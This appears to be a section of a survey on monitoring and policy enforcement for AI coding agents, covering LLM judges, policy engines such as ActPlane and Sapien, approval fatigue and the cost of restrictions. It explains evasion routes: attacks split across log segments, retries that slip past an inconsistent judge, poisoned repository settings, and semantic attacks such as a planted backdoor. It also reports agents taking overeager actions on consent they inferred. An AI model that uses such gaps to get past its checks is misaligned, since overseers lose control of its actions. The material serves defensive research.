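The ACE corpus makes it possible to test a judge on types of attack that its examples don't include. King and colleagues asked three Qwen models, without further training, to label finished sessions as benign or malicious and state their confidence. With only an instruction to look for attacks, the models did little better than guessing. They then added descriptions of common attacks to the prompt and told the models to consider the evidence in relation to the user's task. Finally, they added 14 labelled sessions, half of them malicious and none from the attack family under test.

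These are the AUROCs on the missing families, using both the conversation and the system calls:

| Judge | Bare instruction | With attack descriptions | With descriptions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.520 | 0.747 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.512 | 0.601 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.502 | 0.625 | 0.723 |

The examples raised the scores by 8.2 to 20.9 percentage points, even though none came from the family being tested. In a separate test with examples from every family, Qwen3-80B scored almost the same with three random sets of examples, from 0.837 to 0.845. A team might therefore gain a lot from a small set of labelled sessions without having to find the best ones.

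The descriptions given to the judges also covered what attacks look like, so they worked partly like signature rules, and the test did not isolate the effect of comparing actions with requests. This comparison is also a weak defence against the ACE attacks that come from the user, because the harmful action may be exactly what the user asked for.

### Suspicion without a request

A judge without the user's request can only assess whether the activity itself looks suspicious. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues tested this situation in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) with AuditBench, a set of 51 scenarios made from Linux and Windows audit logs. The logs contained no user request, and the activity did not come from coding agents.

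In one part of the test, five models from 2025 checked segments of a public set of logs for attacks. All five caught every attack, but they also flagged some of the 145 harmless segments, from 12 (8.3%) for GPT-5 to 116 (80%) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better.

Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four of the models shared. In 18 cases, the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. For example, two models took a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as a sign that someone was destroying evidence. The explanations mentioned the order of events in 17 cases, and sometimes a suspicious burst of activity. Even the researchers found four of the cases hard to judge without more context, including one in which a system integrity check had been turned off.

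Showing the judge the user's request could prevent some of these errors. If a user asked an agent to delete old logs every week, a scheduled task called "clear_logs" would be expected. But AuditBench does not test whether models would use the request well, and a judge could still give too much weight to an alarming name.

The five models mostly raised different false alarms. In one of the two log formats, 350 of these alarms were each raised by only one or two models. Requiring several models to agree might therefore remove many of them, but it would cost more and could discard correct alerts.

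### Vague requests

A request such as "get the new contractor set up" doesn't specify what access to grant. It probably authorises an invitation to the repository, but perhaps not administrator rights or access to customer data. A lenient judge could approve all three, while a strict one could block even the invitation because the user never mentioned it.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the product's automated check may let a risky action through when the user's intention is ambiguous or when it has too little information about the environment to recognise the risk. For example, deleting a database could be routine if it is a test copy but disastrous if customers depend on it, and the request may not make clear which it is.

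Anthropic explains that auto mode reduces the problem by focusing on actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. An unnecessary edit to a local file matters less, since the developer can usually undo it. Asking the user is the safest response to real ambiguity, as long as the questions stay rare.

Requests also change during a session. A developer may start with "fix the login page" and later add "don't publish anything yet". The judge needs both messages, because the first alone could be read as allowing the agent to publish the fix. A statement of the user's intentions written only at the start would omit the new limit.

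### Long sessions

A long session may contain more text than a judge model can read at once, so the harness has to shorten or divide it. Shortening it can improve detection. King and colleagues gave their judges the system calls in four forms. The judges averaged an AUROC of 0.669 with a short summary of counts, network addresses and temporary files, compared with 0.583 with the complete log in order, even though the log contained more information.

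A summary used to compare an agent's actions with the user's request must preserve, above all, the user's limits and the source of each instruction. For example, if a file suggested inviting a collaborator and the summary omits that source, the judge loses the best evidence against the invitation.

Dividing the log can also hide attacks that span segments. Anand and colleagues had each model judge the segments of a log separately. If an agent reads a password in one segment and uploads it in the next, neither segment shows the whole theft. AScope avoids this by connecting events into chains before passing them to its judge, but it passes only the highest-scoring chains, so a harmful chain with a low score would never reach the judge.

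### Inconsistent verdicts, delay and cost

A language model acting as a judge can give different answers to the same question, so it may block an action in one run and allow it in another. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering the randomness of the model's output, as Anand and colleagues did where the model allowed it. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three runs but did not report how much the runs differed.

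How the evidence is presented also affects the verdict. Anand and colleagues gave the models some scenarios in two log formats, and only one of the 75 resulting false alarms occurred in both. Rewording the instructions helped some models and made others worse on the same task. A team therefore needs to retest its judge after changing the model, instructions or log format.

Inconsistency is especially risky when an agent can retry. If a judge blocks a harmful action 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the action has a 27% chance of getting through at least once in three attempts. Real errors are probably not independent, but the calculation shows why HARDE's judge also checks for suspicious patterns of retries. Untrusted text can also mislead a judge that reads it.

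Every check adds delay and uses computing time. If a judge takes two seconds per tool call, a session with 100 calls takes over three minutes longer. Anthropic says the effect of auto mode on delay and cost may be small. HARDE's trigger saves time by skipping the judge for some low-risk actions, such as reading a file.

AScope's analysis is more thorough but takes longer. Cai and colleagues found that AScope took 52 to 197 seconds to analyse one scenario of about 2,000 log entries, depending on the language model. It is therefore better suited to reviewing finished sessions than to checking actions as they happen.

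## Policy rules: what they can express and enforce

If a company has decided that its agents must never publish code without approval, it can write that as a policy rule, and an ordinary program can apply the rule the same way every time. A judge model may let an agent publish code once and block the same action later.

### The parts of a policy rule

A policy rule takes four inputs and returns a decision:

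decision = rule(actor, action, resource, context)

The actor is the agent or process attempting the action. The action might be reading, deleting or pushing, and the resource is the file, server or repository that the action affects. The context is any other relevant information, such as what the agent did earlier or whether the developer has given approval. The decision is to allow the action, block it or ask a human.

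Endor Labs, a security company, lets organisations write patterns for commands and file paths, and choose whether a match blocks the action, asks the developer or only records an alert. The effect of that choice can depend on the coding tool. Cursor, for instance, refuses a file write that matches a rule set to ask the developer.

A policy rule can use the same pattern as a signature rule, but a match shows only that the organisation has decided whether to allow this kind of action. A policy can forbid harmless actions and permit dangerous ones. For example, a team testing its company's defences may allow its agent to open a reverse shell on a practice machine, even though a signature rule would match the technique.

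*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines a policy function that takes the agent's identity, the steps it has completed, the action it proposes and a record shared by all the organisation's agents. Ordinary access control, such as a list of permitted tools, is the special case that ignores the completed steps. It can let an agent read a database and send email, but it can't withdraw the email permission once the agent has read confidential data. The shared record makes it possible to write rules that involve several agents. For example, a bank may have to keep what its advisers know about pending deals from its traders, and neither side's agent breaks that rule alone.

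This work is conceptual, with no experiments, and two of its three authors are from Kyvvu, a company building such a system.

### Defaults and precedence

A policy needs a default for actions that no rule covers. A default-allow policy permits them, including any dangerous action that the rule writer forgot to forbid. A default-deny policy blocks them, which also stops harmless actions that the writer forgot to permit.

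Default-deny is safer, but someone has to list everything the agent legitimately needs. For a coding agent, that list is long, especially if the rules apply to system calls.

The check can also fail, and the policy should specify in advance what happens then. Kaptein and colleagues argue that agents should stop whenever the policy engine is unavailable, at least where regulations require guarantees. Endor Labs does the opposite when checking software packages, allowing the installation to proceed if a lookup fails or takes too long. This lets developers keep working during an outage, but it could also let a malicious package through.

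When several rules match the same action, the policy needs an order of precedence. In a common order, block rules override ask rules, and ask rules override allow rules, so adding a permission can never cancel a prohibition. Some systems instead apply the first matching rule or the most specific one. This makes exceptions easier to write, but one careless permission can override a prohibition.

Kaptein and colleagues avoid ranking the rules. Each rule gives the probability p that the action violates it, and the engine combines these into the probability of at least one violation:

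combined probability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Three rules that each return 0.3 give 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. Several rules with low scores can therefore together block an action that none of them would block alone, which whoever added the last rule might not expect. The formula is also meaningful only if the numbers are real probabilities, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the data needed to calibrate them doesn't exist yet at sufficient scale.

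### A policy with three rules

Suppose a team writes three rules for the agent that repairs its tests:

- Block reads of credential files.
- Ask before pushing code outside the project.
- Allow the test command.

Block takes precedence over ask, and ask over allow. The harness asks the developer about any tool call that the rules don't cover. The table shows how this policy handles four tool calls. Many projects keep their passwords in the settings file `.env`.

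| Tool call | Check on tool calls | Check in the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Open `.env` | Blocks the read | Blocks the read |
| Push the code to a public repository | Asks the developer | Detects a connection, but may not know which repository it is for |
| Add a new software library | Asks, because no rule covers this | Detects a download and new files |
| Run the tests, using a script that reads `.env` | Allows the command | Lets the script start, then blocks the read |

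In the last case, both checks apply the policy correctly, but the script's attempt to open `.env` reaches only the check in the operating system.

The read is blocked only because permission to run the tests doesn't cover everything the tests do. If it did, and if it took precedence over the rule blocking the read, the script could read any file. If the tests turn out to need something in `.env`, such as a password for a test database, the team could give them a separate password with few rights instead of access to the whole file.

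### Rules that depend on earlier actions

A rule that blocks reads of `.env` can be checked against a single event, because the file's name is enough to decide. Other rules depend on several events. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Data read from .env must not reach the network". Reading the file and using the network are each allowed, so enforcing this rule requires a record of earlier events.

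The simplest way to do this is a state machine, which stores the current state of the session and changes it when certain events occur:

| Current state | Event | Decision | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Connect to the network | Allow | Clean |
| Clean | Read `.env` | Allow | Exposed |
| Exposed | Connect to the network | Block | Exposed |

A single state for the whole session, like CloneGuard's session mark, is too crude because it also blocks harmless documentation lookups after the agent has read `.env`.

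ActPlane, whose developers include some of the researchers behind AgentSight, attaches the state to individual processes and files instead. It uses labels that follow the data:

1. A script opens `.env` and receives the label "secret".
2. The script writes a temporary file, which receives the label too.
3. An upload program opens the temporary file and also receives the label.
4. The upload program tries to contact an outside server, and ActPlane blocks the connection.

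A separate program that looks up documentation never receives the label, so it can still use the network. AgentLoupe uses similar labels to trace an event back to its cause, while ActPlane uses them to decide whether to allow an action.

Labels still block some harmless actions. ActPlane labels a whole process rather than specific data, so it would also stop a program that reads `.env` and then sends unrelated data. The labels don't expire, and in a long session they can spread to much of the agent's work unless the rule's author clears them.

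Another problem arises if the harness's built-in file tool reads `.env`. The harness itself then receives the label, and its next request to the language model goes over the network. Applied literally, the rule would block that request and stop the agent from working. The team would have to exempt the model provider's address and accept that the provider may receive the passwords.

Some rules depend on the order of actions. For example, "Run tests before committing" should mean that the tests passed after the latest edit. ActPlane can express this by allowing a commit only if the test command has finished successfully since the last change to a source file. In the sequence "edit, test, edit, commit", it blocks the commit because the second edit made the test result out of date.

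### Allowed sequences in Sapien

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies default-deny to whole sequences of tool calls. Each policy describes which calls an agent may make and in what order, and Sapien denies every other call. A language model writes a new policy for each request, so the rules come from the user's words rather than a standing decision by the organisation. The model receives only the request and the tools' documentation, so instructions that an attacker has planted elsewhere cannot influence the policy.

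For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices before it pays anything. It may then pay only Acme, and only an amount that appears in the list. A list of permitted tools could allow payments, but it couldn't restrict the amount based on what the agent had read earlier.

Some requests don't specify what the agent will have to do. If a user asks an agent to complete the tasks on an online to-do list, Sapien first lets the agent only fetch the list, then writes rules for the tasks on it. This is reasonable if the user controls the list, but anyone else who can edit it can also influence the rules.

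Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies under a severe assumption, that an attacker already controls the agent completely. They then checked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. For comparison, they had a model write a list of permitted tools for each task. The table shows the share of attacks that each kind of policy ruled out:

| Test | Attacks | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
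|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The attacks in Toolathlon, a collection of longer tasks, mostly use the same tools as the task itself, so a list of permitted tools can do little to stop them. Even Sapien's finer rules let about a third of the attacks through in the full test.

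The restrictions did little harm to the agents' work. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without any policy. Sapien also slowed the agents, mostly because of the time needed to write the policy. The average task in the full Toolathlon test took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it.

These results may not carry over to coding agents. Tiffany and colleagues switched off Toolathlon's tool for running arbitrary Python code and made Sapien restrict which terminal commands the agent could use. A coding agent spends much of its time running code it has just written, and a rule about tool calls can't easily limit what that code does. Sapien also relies on tools behaving as their documentation describes, so it would miss the test script that reads `.env`.

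### What a monitor can guarantee

A monitor that watches a program and stops it before a forbidden step can enforce only some policies. According to Basin's (2012) summary of Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the policy must be a safety property. This means that the sequence of actions in a single run must be enough to show whether that run complies, and that any violation must happen at a definite point, after which nothing the program does can undo it.

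Three policies for a coding agent show where the limit lies:

| Policy | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping the agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never commit untested code | Yes | The forbidden commit happens at a definite moment |
| Revoke every temporary key eventually | No | The agent could always still do it later |
| Publish nothing that depends on a password | No | One run doesn't show what the agent would have published if the password had been different |

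Stopping the agent would make the problem worse, because the agent could then never revoke the temporary keys. The team can replace the policy with one that is violated at a definite point, such as "start no new task until the key is revoked".

Enforcing the policy about passwords requires a stricter rule that depends only on events in the current run. ActPlane's labels can express one, such as "no process with this label may connect to the network." However, this rule also blocks some connections that reveal nothing. Labels also can't track information that leaks indirectly, for example through the timing of an agent's permitted actions.

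Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only stop a program. Later research showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can also suppress individual actions or insert new ones. Many harnesses can suppress an action by refusing one tool call and letting the agent continue. A harness could also insert actions, such as running the tests whenever an agent tries to commit.

### The rules that projects write

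Zheng and colleagues studied which rules developers give their coding agents. They collected the agents' instruction files from 64 popular public repositories and divided them into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 were policies that required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent might do. Language models sorted the statements, and people checked a sample of 100.

| What the policy concerns | Share of the 1,361 policies | Example |
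|---|---|---|
| Only reasoning, communication or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of files | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables to another |
| One event | 29% | Never push directly to the main version |
| Several events | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

ActPlane is designed for the 607 policies about events, or 45% of the total. Tools that analyse source code are better suited to the policies about file contents. A system-call monitor cannot detect whether an agent has explained its reasoning.

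Most policies also leave out something that a program would need to enforce them. Of the 1,127 policies that aren't about reasoning or style, only 26.4% name every command, path or pattern involved. Another 64.2% require knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". The remaining 9.4%, such as a ban on updating software libraries without approval, depend on the current task. Policies about several events are the hardest to check and also the least precisely written, with 95% incomplete in one of these ways.

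These shares might differ for a company's own security policies. The sample favoured recent projects that build AI agents, and many of the instructions are advice on good development practice. A security team that expects a program to enforce its rules would presumably write them more precisely.

Zheng and colleagues had a coding agent fill in the missing details. It read each of the 607 policies along with the project it came from, then wrote a rule in ActPlane's language. ActPlane accepted all the rules, though two needed a second attempt. The average cost was about three cents per policy. So the agent can write valid rules, but a valid rule can still forbid the wrong thing.

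### ActPlane compared with other checks

To test how well such rules work, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 of the policies and had a coding agent create five short sessions for each. Two sessions complied with the policy but came close to breaking it or appeared to break it. The other three broke it directly in a tool call, inside a script or through another file that appeared harmless.

The evaluation of ActPlane compared it with a language model that judged each tool call, text patterns applied to tool calls, and FIDES, a system that tracks data flow between tool calls. It also included a version of ActPlane that blocked actions without explaining why.

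| Check | Violations handled correctly, out of 114 | Compliant sessions disrupted, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

A violation counted as handled correctly only if it triggered the check and the agent then moved towards compliance. The version without explanations did badly because, although it detected 75.4% of the violations, the agent complied after fewer than a third of those detections. When the check gave an explanation, such as "run the tests first", the agent nearly always complied.

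ActPlane's advantage came mainly from violations inside scripts and other files, where the checks on tool calls caught few or none. All the systems handled direct violations about equally well. The test contained two indirect violations for every direct one, so it favours ActPlane more than a test with mostly direct violations would.

Disrupting 24% of compliant sessions (18 of 76) would be far too much in daily work. These sessions were designed to resemble violations, so the rate should be lower for ordinary tasks, but the test doesn't show how much lower. Of the 18 errors, 17 occurred because the agent that translated the policies wrote rules that were too broad.

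Better rules can also catch more violations. Zheng and colleagues showed the translating agent what had gone wrong in the 28 violations that ActPlane had not handled correctly. After one revision of the rules, ActPlane handled 26 of them correctly. The researchers repeated only these 28 sessions, so they don't know whether the new rules would disrupt compliant work more often.

The monitoring itself adds little delay. With 32 active rules, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's tool calls by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel, which starts many programs and opens many files, by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown was at most 8.4%. No rule fired in these measurements, so they don't include the time an agent needs to recover from a blocked action.

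A separate test gave an agent 361 office and administration tasks with unsafe instructions. Without ActPlane, the agent followed those instructions in 106 tasks. Using rules that a language model wrote from the task descriptions, ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. Some of the other 28 involved harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane cannot block, and some involved changes within online services. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it.

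### Gaps in the rules

Ravindran and Deochake (2026) warn in *ToolGuardian* that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A program that applies its rules consistently can still make bad decisions if a rule is wrong, an exception is missing or a tool's description is incomplete.

Ravindran and Deochake's system, ToolGuardian, decides whether an agent may use a tool for a given task. With its full set of rules, it classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, but this is weak evidence about new cases because they had designed the scenarios and the rules together. Removing the rules about combinations of actions from a version written as ordinary program code was more informative. That version still judged all 12 single actions correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios. One harmful combination is reading records from a database and then using them to update a project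 on an outside service. Each tool is acceptable by itself, so someone has to think of the combination before a rule can forbid it.

An attacker can also misuse an action that the policy has to permit. One task in the Sapien test was to collect interview feedback in a file, and the attacker wanted to change a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. A rule can specify which file the agent may write, but it can't easily check whether the summary is honest. Attacks of this kind, where the harm depends on what the text means, made up more than 80% of those that Sapien failed to rule out. Coding agents pose the same difficulty, since an agent allowed to edit the login code can repair it or add a backdoor.

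Sapien can use a language model to check such content, and the model's answer can only narrow what the other rules allow. An attacker who fools the model still can't change the recipient of a payment if the policy has fixed it. In their calculations, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker always fooled the model.

A rule that names a particular program can also miss other programs that do the same thing. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rule about the standard Git program wouldn't recognise a substitute, although ActPlane would still observe the substitute's network connections and the files it writes. Rules about resources, such as which servers an agent may contact, are therefore more robust than rules about commands. Signature rules similarly work better when they describe an attack's effect instead of its wording.

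### Protecting the rules from the agent

Even a complete policy can't be relied on if the agent or files in the project can change it. Teams like to keep an agent's settings in the project so that everyone who copies it gets the same ones. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed that settings files in a repository could make Claude Code run commands and expose access keys. Anthropic had fixed these flaws before publication.

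ActPlane protects the organisation's rules by loading them into the operating system's kernel before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions for itself and the processes it starts, but it can't remove or loosen the rules it inherited. The kernel checks every addition. For example, if an inherited rule blocks commits unless the tests have passed, the agent can't add a label that makes it look as if they have. A hijacked agent could drop the restrictions it had set for itself, but the organisation's rules would stay in force.

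This protection depends on when a rule was loaded, regardless of who wrote it. If a language model derives the initial rules from a repository's instruction file, an attacker who has changed that file could weaken those rules before the agent starts. An organisation should therefore keep its essential rules where the repository's contributors can't edit them.

Kaptein and colleagues suggest a further check for changes to the agent itself. The organisation stores a digital fingerprint of the agent's approved instructions and tools, and the policy engine compares it with the current version at the start of each task. A mismatch stops the agent until someone registers the new version. The comparison can't detect changes that the agent makes during the task.

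ActPlane's guarantee holds only while the kernel is intact, so it fails if an attacker gains full control of the machine. Checks that run only through the harness's hooks give weaker protection. Endor Labs, whose rules work this way, describes them as "guardrails for agent behavior, not a security boundary".

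## Unclear rules, interruptions and the cost of restriction

An organisation can tell its agents in one sentence never to delete anything permanently, but an ordinary program can't apply that sentence. A text pattern would have to list every deletion command, every database statement that removes records and every cloud service's way of erasing files. Someone would also have to extend the list whenever the team adopted a new tool. ActPlane's developers found that most project rules leave out such details. The organisation can instead keep the rule in ordinary language and have a language model judge each action against it. The model already recognises most of the commands, and someone who can't program can write or change the rule. However, a deterministic check is more consistent, and its answers are easier to trace to a condition.

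Checking an action against a rule is a narrower task than comparing it with the user's request. Under a rule against permanent deletion, for example, the model only has to decide whether the action permanently deletes something, not whether the user wanted that. Claude Code's auto mode makes both checks. Anthropic supplies fixed instructions for interpreting actions and more than twenty default rules about what to block. Organisations can edit the default rules in plain language, add exceptions and describe which repositories and services they trust.

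### Beno's test of 28 rules

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested how well models apply such rules. Most of the models were decision models, a new type that takes an action and a list of questions and returns a probability for each question without writing text. Ordinary code then uses the probabilities to allow the action, block it or ask the user. Decision models can be fast and cheap. Jev 1.14, for example, took a median of 120 milliseconds per request and cost $0.46 per thousand requests, so checking 200 tool calls would add about 24 seconds and cost 9 cents.

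GPT-6 wrote 2,643 synthetic tool calls and labelled each one against 28 rules. Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled them without seeing the first labels, and the two sets of labels matched 99.9% of the time. Many of the harmless calls resemble dangerous ones, such as a trial run of a deletion or a note that quotes a delete command. Beno tested 22 decision models and two general ones on 1,108 calls set aside for testing. The main results cover the 23 rules that block or ask by default and need no information beyond the tool call.

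Each rule came in two versions. The short version was a one-sentence definition, and the long version added examples and counterexamples. For permanent deletion, the long version makes clear that removing a folder of generated files counts, even if a comment calls it safe, and that overwriting a file with new content does not. Jev 1.14 did much better with the long version:

| Measure | Definition only | With examples and counterexamples |
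|---|---|---|
| Recall, per rule | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| False-positive rate, per rule | 2.49% | 0.83% |
| Dangerous actions that no relevant rule caught | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Harmless actions interrupted | 77 of 252 (30.6%) | 12 of 252 (4.8%) |

The false-positive rate is only 2.49% per rule, but each action is checked against 23 rules, and one false match is enough to interrupt it. If the errors were independent, 44% of harmless actions would trigger at least one rule. The actual figure was lower, probably because the same confusing actions tend to trigger several rules. Beno therefore advises builders to count interruptions per action instead of false positives per rule.

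The long version raised recall for all 23 models still available, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. Beno also replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions. This changed recall by at most half a point for the ten strongest models but lowered it by 2 to 10 points for six weaker ones. Strong models apparently already recognise the commands but lack information about what the organisation intends the rule to cover.

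The improvement carried over to 16 new scenarios written after the first tests. On these, Jev's recall rose from 84.6% to 95.6%, and the number of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 15 to 4 out of 60.

Truncating long actions reduced recall more than choosing a weaker model did. Beno took 20 actions larger than 16 kibibytes, roughly 16,000 characters, and gave the models only the beginning of each. Recall fell by 9 to 39 points for 19 of the 21 models tested. With the long rules, ten models all fell from 100% to 65.2%, because the evidence for the violations they missed was in the part they didn't receive. The cause is clear, but 20 actions are too few to estimate the effect precisely.

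Hosted models can also change without notice. When Beno repeated identical requests two weeks apart, recall changed by 2.5 to 3.8 points on two of the models.

The results need some caution, partly because Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells the policy engine that the study was meant to improve. The tool calls are also synthetic. The labels follow the same detailed boundaries as the long rules, so some of the "misses" with short definitions may be reasonable, narrower readings. For instance, a model might not classify deleting files the agent can regenerate as permanent deletion, and an organisation that agreed would count the long rule's match as a false alarm.

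Beno also did not establish how well the models would perform against a determined attacker. Some test calls contained instructions aimed at the model, but Beno cites separate work in which ordinary-looking background details turned correct decisions into errors.

### How many interruptions a session brings

If 4.8% of harmless actions are interrupted, a session with 200 of them has about 10 interruptions. At 30.6%, it has about 61. Not all of these reach the developer. By default, 13 of the 23 rules prompt the developer, while the other 10 block the action, and the agent can then try something else.

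The false-positive rate may be lower in ordinary work. The test set contains deliberate near-misses, whereas much of what a coding agent does, such as reading source code or running tests, does not resemble a violation. Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, which is an average of less than one wrong block per 200-call session.

The two rates aren't directly comparable, because auto mode applies different rules, considers the user's request and allows edits inside the project without checking them with the model. Auto mode also missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it.

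### Approval fatigue

People who see many harmless prompts stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Each unnecessary prompt therefore takes a few seconds of the developer's time and also makes them less likely to read later ones.

In the most direct measurement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they thought was a coding study. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

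These figures may overstate the problem. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had no code of their own to lose. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth one. Anthropic ran the study while preparing to replace most such prompts with auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Even an accurate rule achieves little if users don't read its prompts. A rule that asks the user stops a harmful action only if the rule matches and the user then refuses. With Jev's recall of 98.2%, that happens about 17% of the time early on, when the user is attentive, and about 5% of the time after 50 prompts. Going back to the short definitions, with 89.3% recall, would lower the early figure only to 15%. These estimates combine results from two very different studies, so they are only illustrative, but they suggest that the main benefit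 of the longer rules may be fewer interruptions.

Developers reported similar habits in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 users of coding agents by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026). Of those surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets and 36% for using the internet or outside services. Among careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one kind without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected the agent's changes line by line approved four of the riskier kinds of action more carefully. Wu and colleagues suggest that this gives them something concrete to check.

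Many approval prompts don't include an explanation of what the command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt lacked this explanation, as with a request to run a project's setup script.

People do object when they find a question meaningful. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Users will reject some plans for their quality rather than their safety, so the comparison shows that users read the plans but doesn't show that they would notice an attack.

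*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes from a simulation that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the important ones remain. In the simulation, each prompt makes the next approval more likely. The strength of that effect was assumed, and changing it changed which policy worked best.

If a harness stops asking about actions the user has approved several times, it may make permanent a permission the user gave only because they were tired. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115.

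### What restrictions cost the agent

Blocking an action outright spares the developer a prompt, but the agent may then fail the task or spend more on it. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this cost for twelve language models, each running in a harness such as Claude Code or Codex. The agents attempted the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work such as compiling software and setting up servers. They made three attempts at each task under each of three policies:

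- **Open:** The agent has administrator rights, unrestricted network access and permission to change any file.
- **Ordinary user:** The agent loses its administrator rights.
- **Strict:** The agent can also reach only 205 approved internet domains and its model provider, and can change files only in its workspace and a few temporary or settings folders.

The operating system enforced the restrictions. Nobody told the agents about them, so an agent discovered a restriction only when an action failed with an ordinary error message.

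All twelve models completed fewer tasks under the strict policy, and all of them cost more to run. The size of the effect varied a great deal, as these five show:

| Model | Success, open | Success, ordinary user | Success, strict | Change in cost, open to strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
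| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |

Most of the drop in success came from the first restriction, the removal of administrator rights. Averaged over the twelve models, success fell from 74% to 61% with that restriction, then to 59% under the strict policy. Many of the tasks assume that the agent can install software for the whole machine. The network and file restrictions might have caused a larger drop if the researchers had added them first, because the later drop couldn't include tasks that had already failed without administrator rights.

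Much of the unevenness comes from the tasks. Seven became impossible under the strict policy, for example because they required a program in a folder that the agent could no longer change. For the other 82, Davidovich and colleagues checked whether the benchmark's own solution still worked:

| Benchmark's solution under the strict policy | Tasks | Success, open | Success, strict | Cost compared with open |
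|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still works | 50 | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times |
| Fails, but another permitted solution exists | 32 | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times |

In the first group, the drop in success is small and could be due to chance. The harm is mostly in tasks where the agent has to find another way to finish.

Models also differ in how they respond when a policy forces them to find another approach. Agents seldom gave up early under any policy. In about 59% of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time, and in 37% it finished with a wrong solution. Several of the openly available models mostly ran out of time, while the OpenAI models in Codex mostly finished with wrong answers. Grok 4.5 retained the largest share of its successes but used the most extra resources to do so.

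The researchers read 200 runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks to see where the extra money went. Nearly all of it went on workarounds, such as building a tool from source code because the agent couldn't install it. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, while the success rate held steady on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. When the same model solved the same task under both the open and strict policies, it used 26% more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) under the strict one.

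The workarounds can also cause false alarms. Of the 2,051 strict runs with complete records, 500 included a blocked network connection, and those runs averaged more than ten blocked attempts each. Some of these attempts were automatic retries by installation programs, and nobody was attacking the agents. A monitor that raised an alert for every blocked connection would have flagged about a quarter of these harmless runs.

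A well-run team could probably restrict its agents with less disruption. Davidovich and colleagues deliberately added no domains for particular tasks, but a team would add the sites its projects need. Telling the agent why an action failed might also prevent some detours, since explanations made a large difference in the ActPlane test. Davidovich and colleagues did not measure how many attacks the restrictions would stop.

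### A few strict rules or many fine ones

NVIDIA recommends a few strict core controls. Agents should reach only approved network destinations, should not write outside their workspace and should never change their own settings files. Neither a developer's settings nor a click on "approve" should override the organisation's block on the most sensitive files. Agents can read and write freely within the workspace, apart from settings files. Specific exceptions cover known needs, and everything else requires approval each time.

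This approach needs few judgements because the rules specify places on the machine and the network. The operating system can enforce them, so the harness can skip many approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, but warns that this is safe only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. Strict rules also stop legitimate work. A team can predict much of this by running its usual build and release procedures under the policy before applying the policy to an agent, as Davidovich and colleagues did with the benchmark's solutions.

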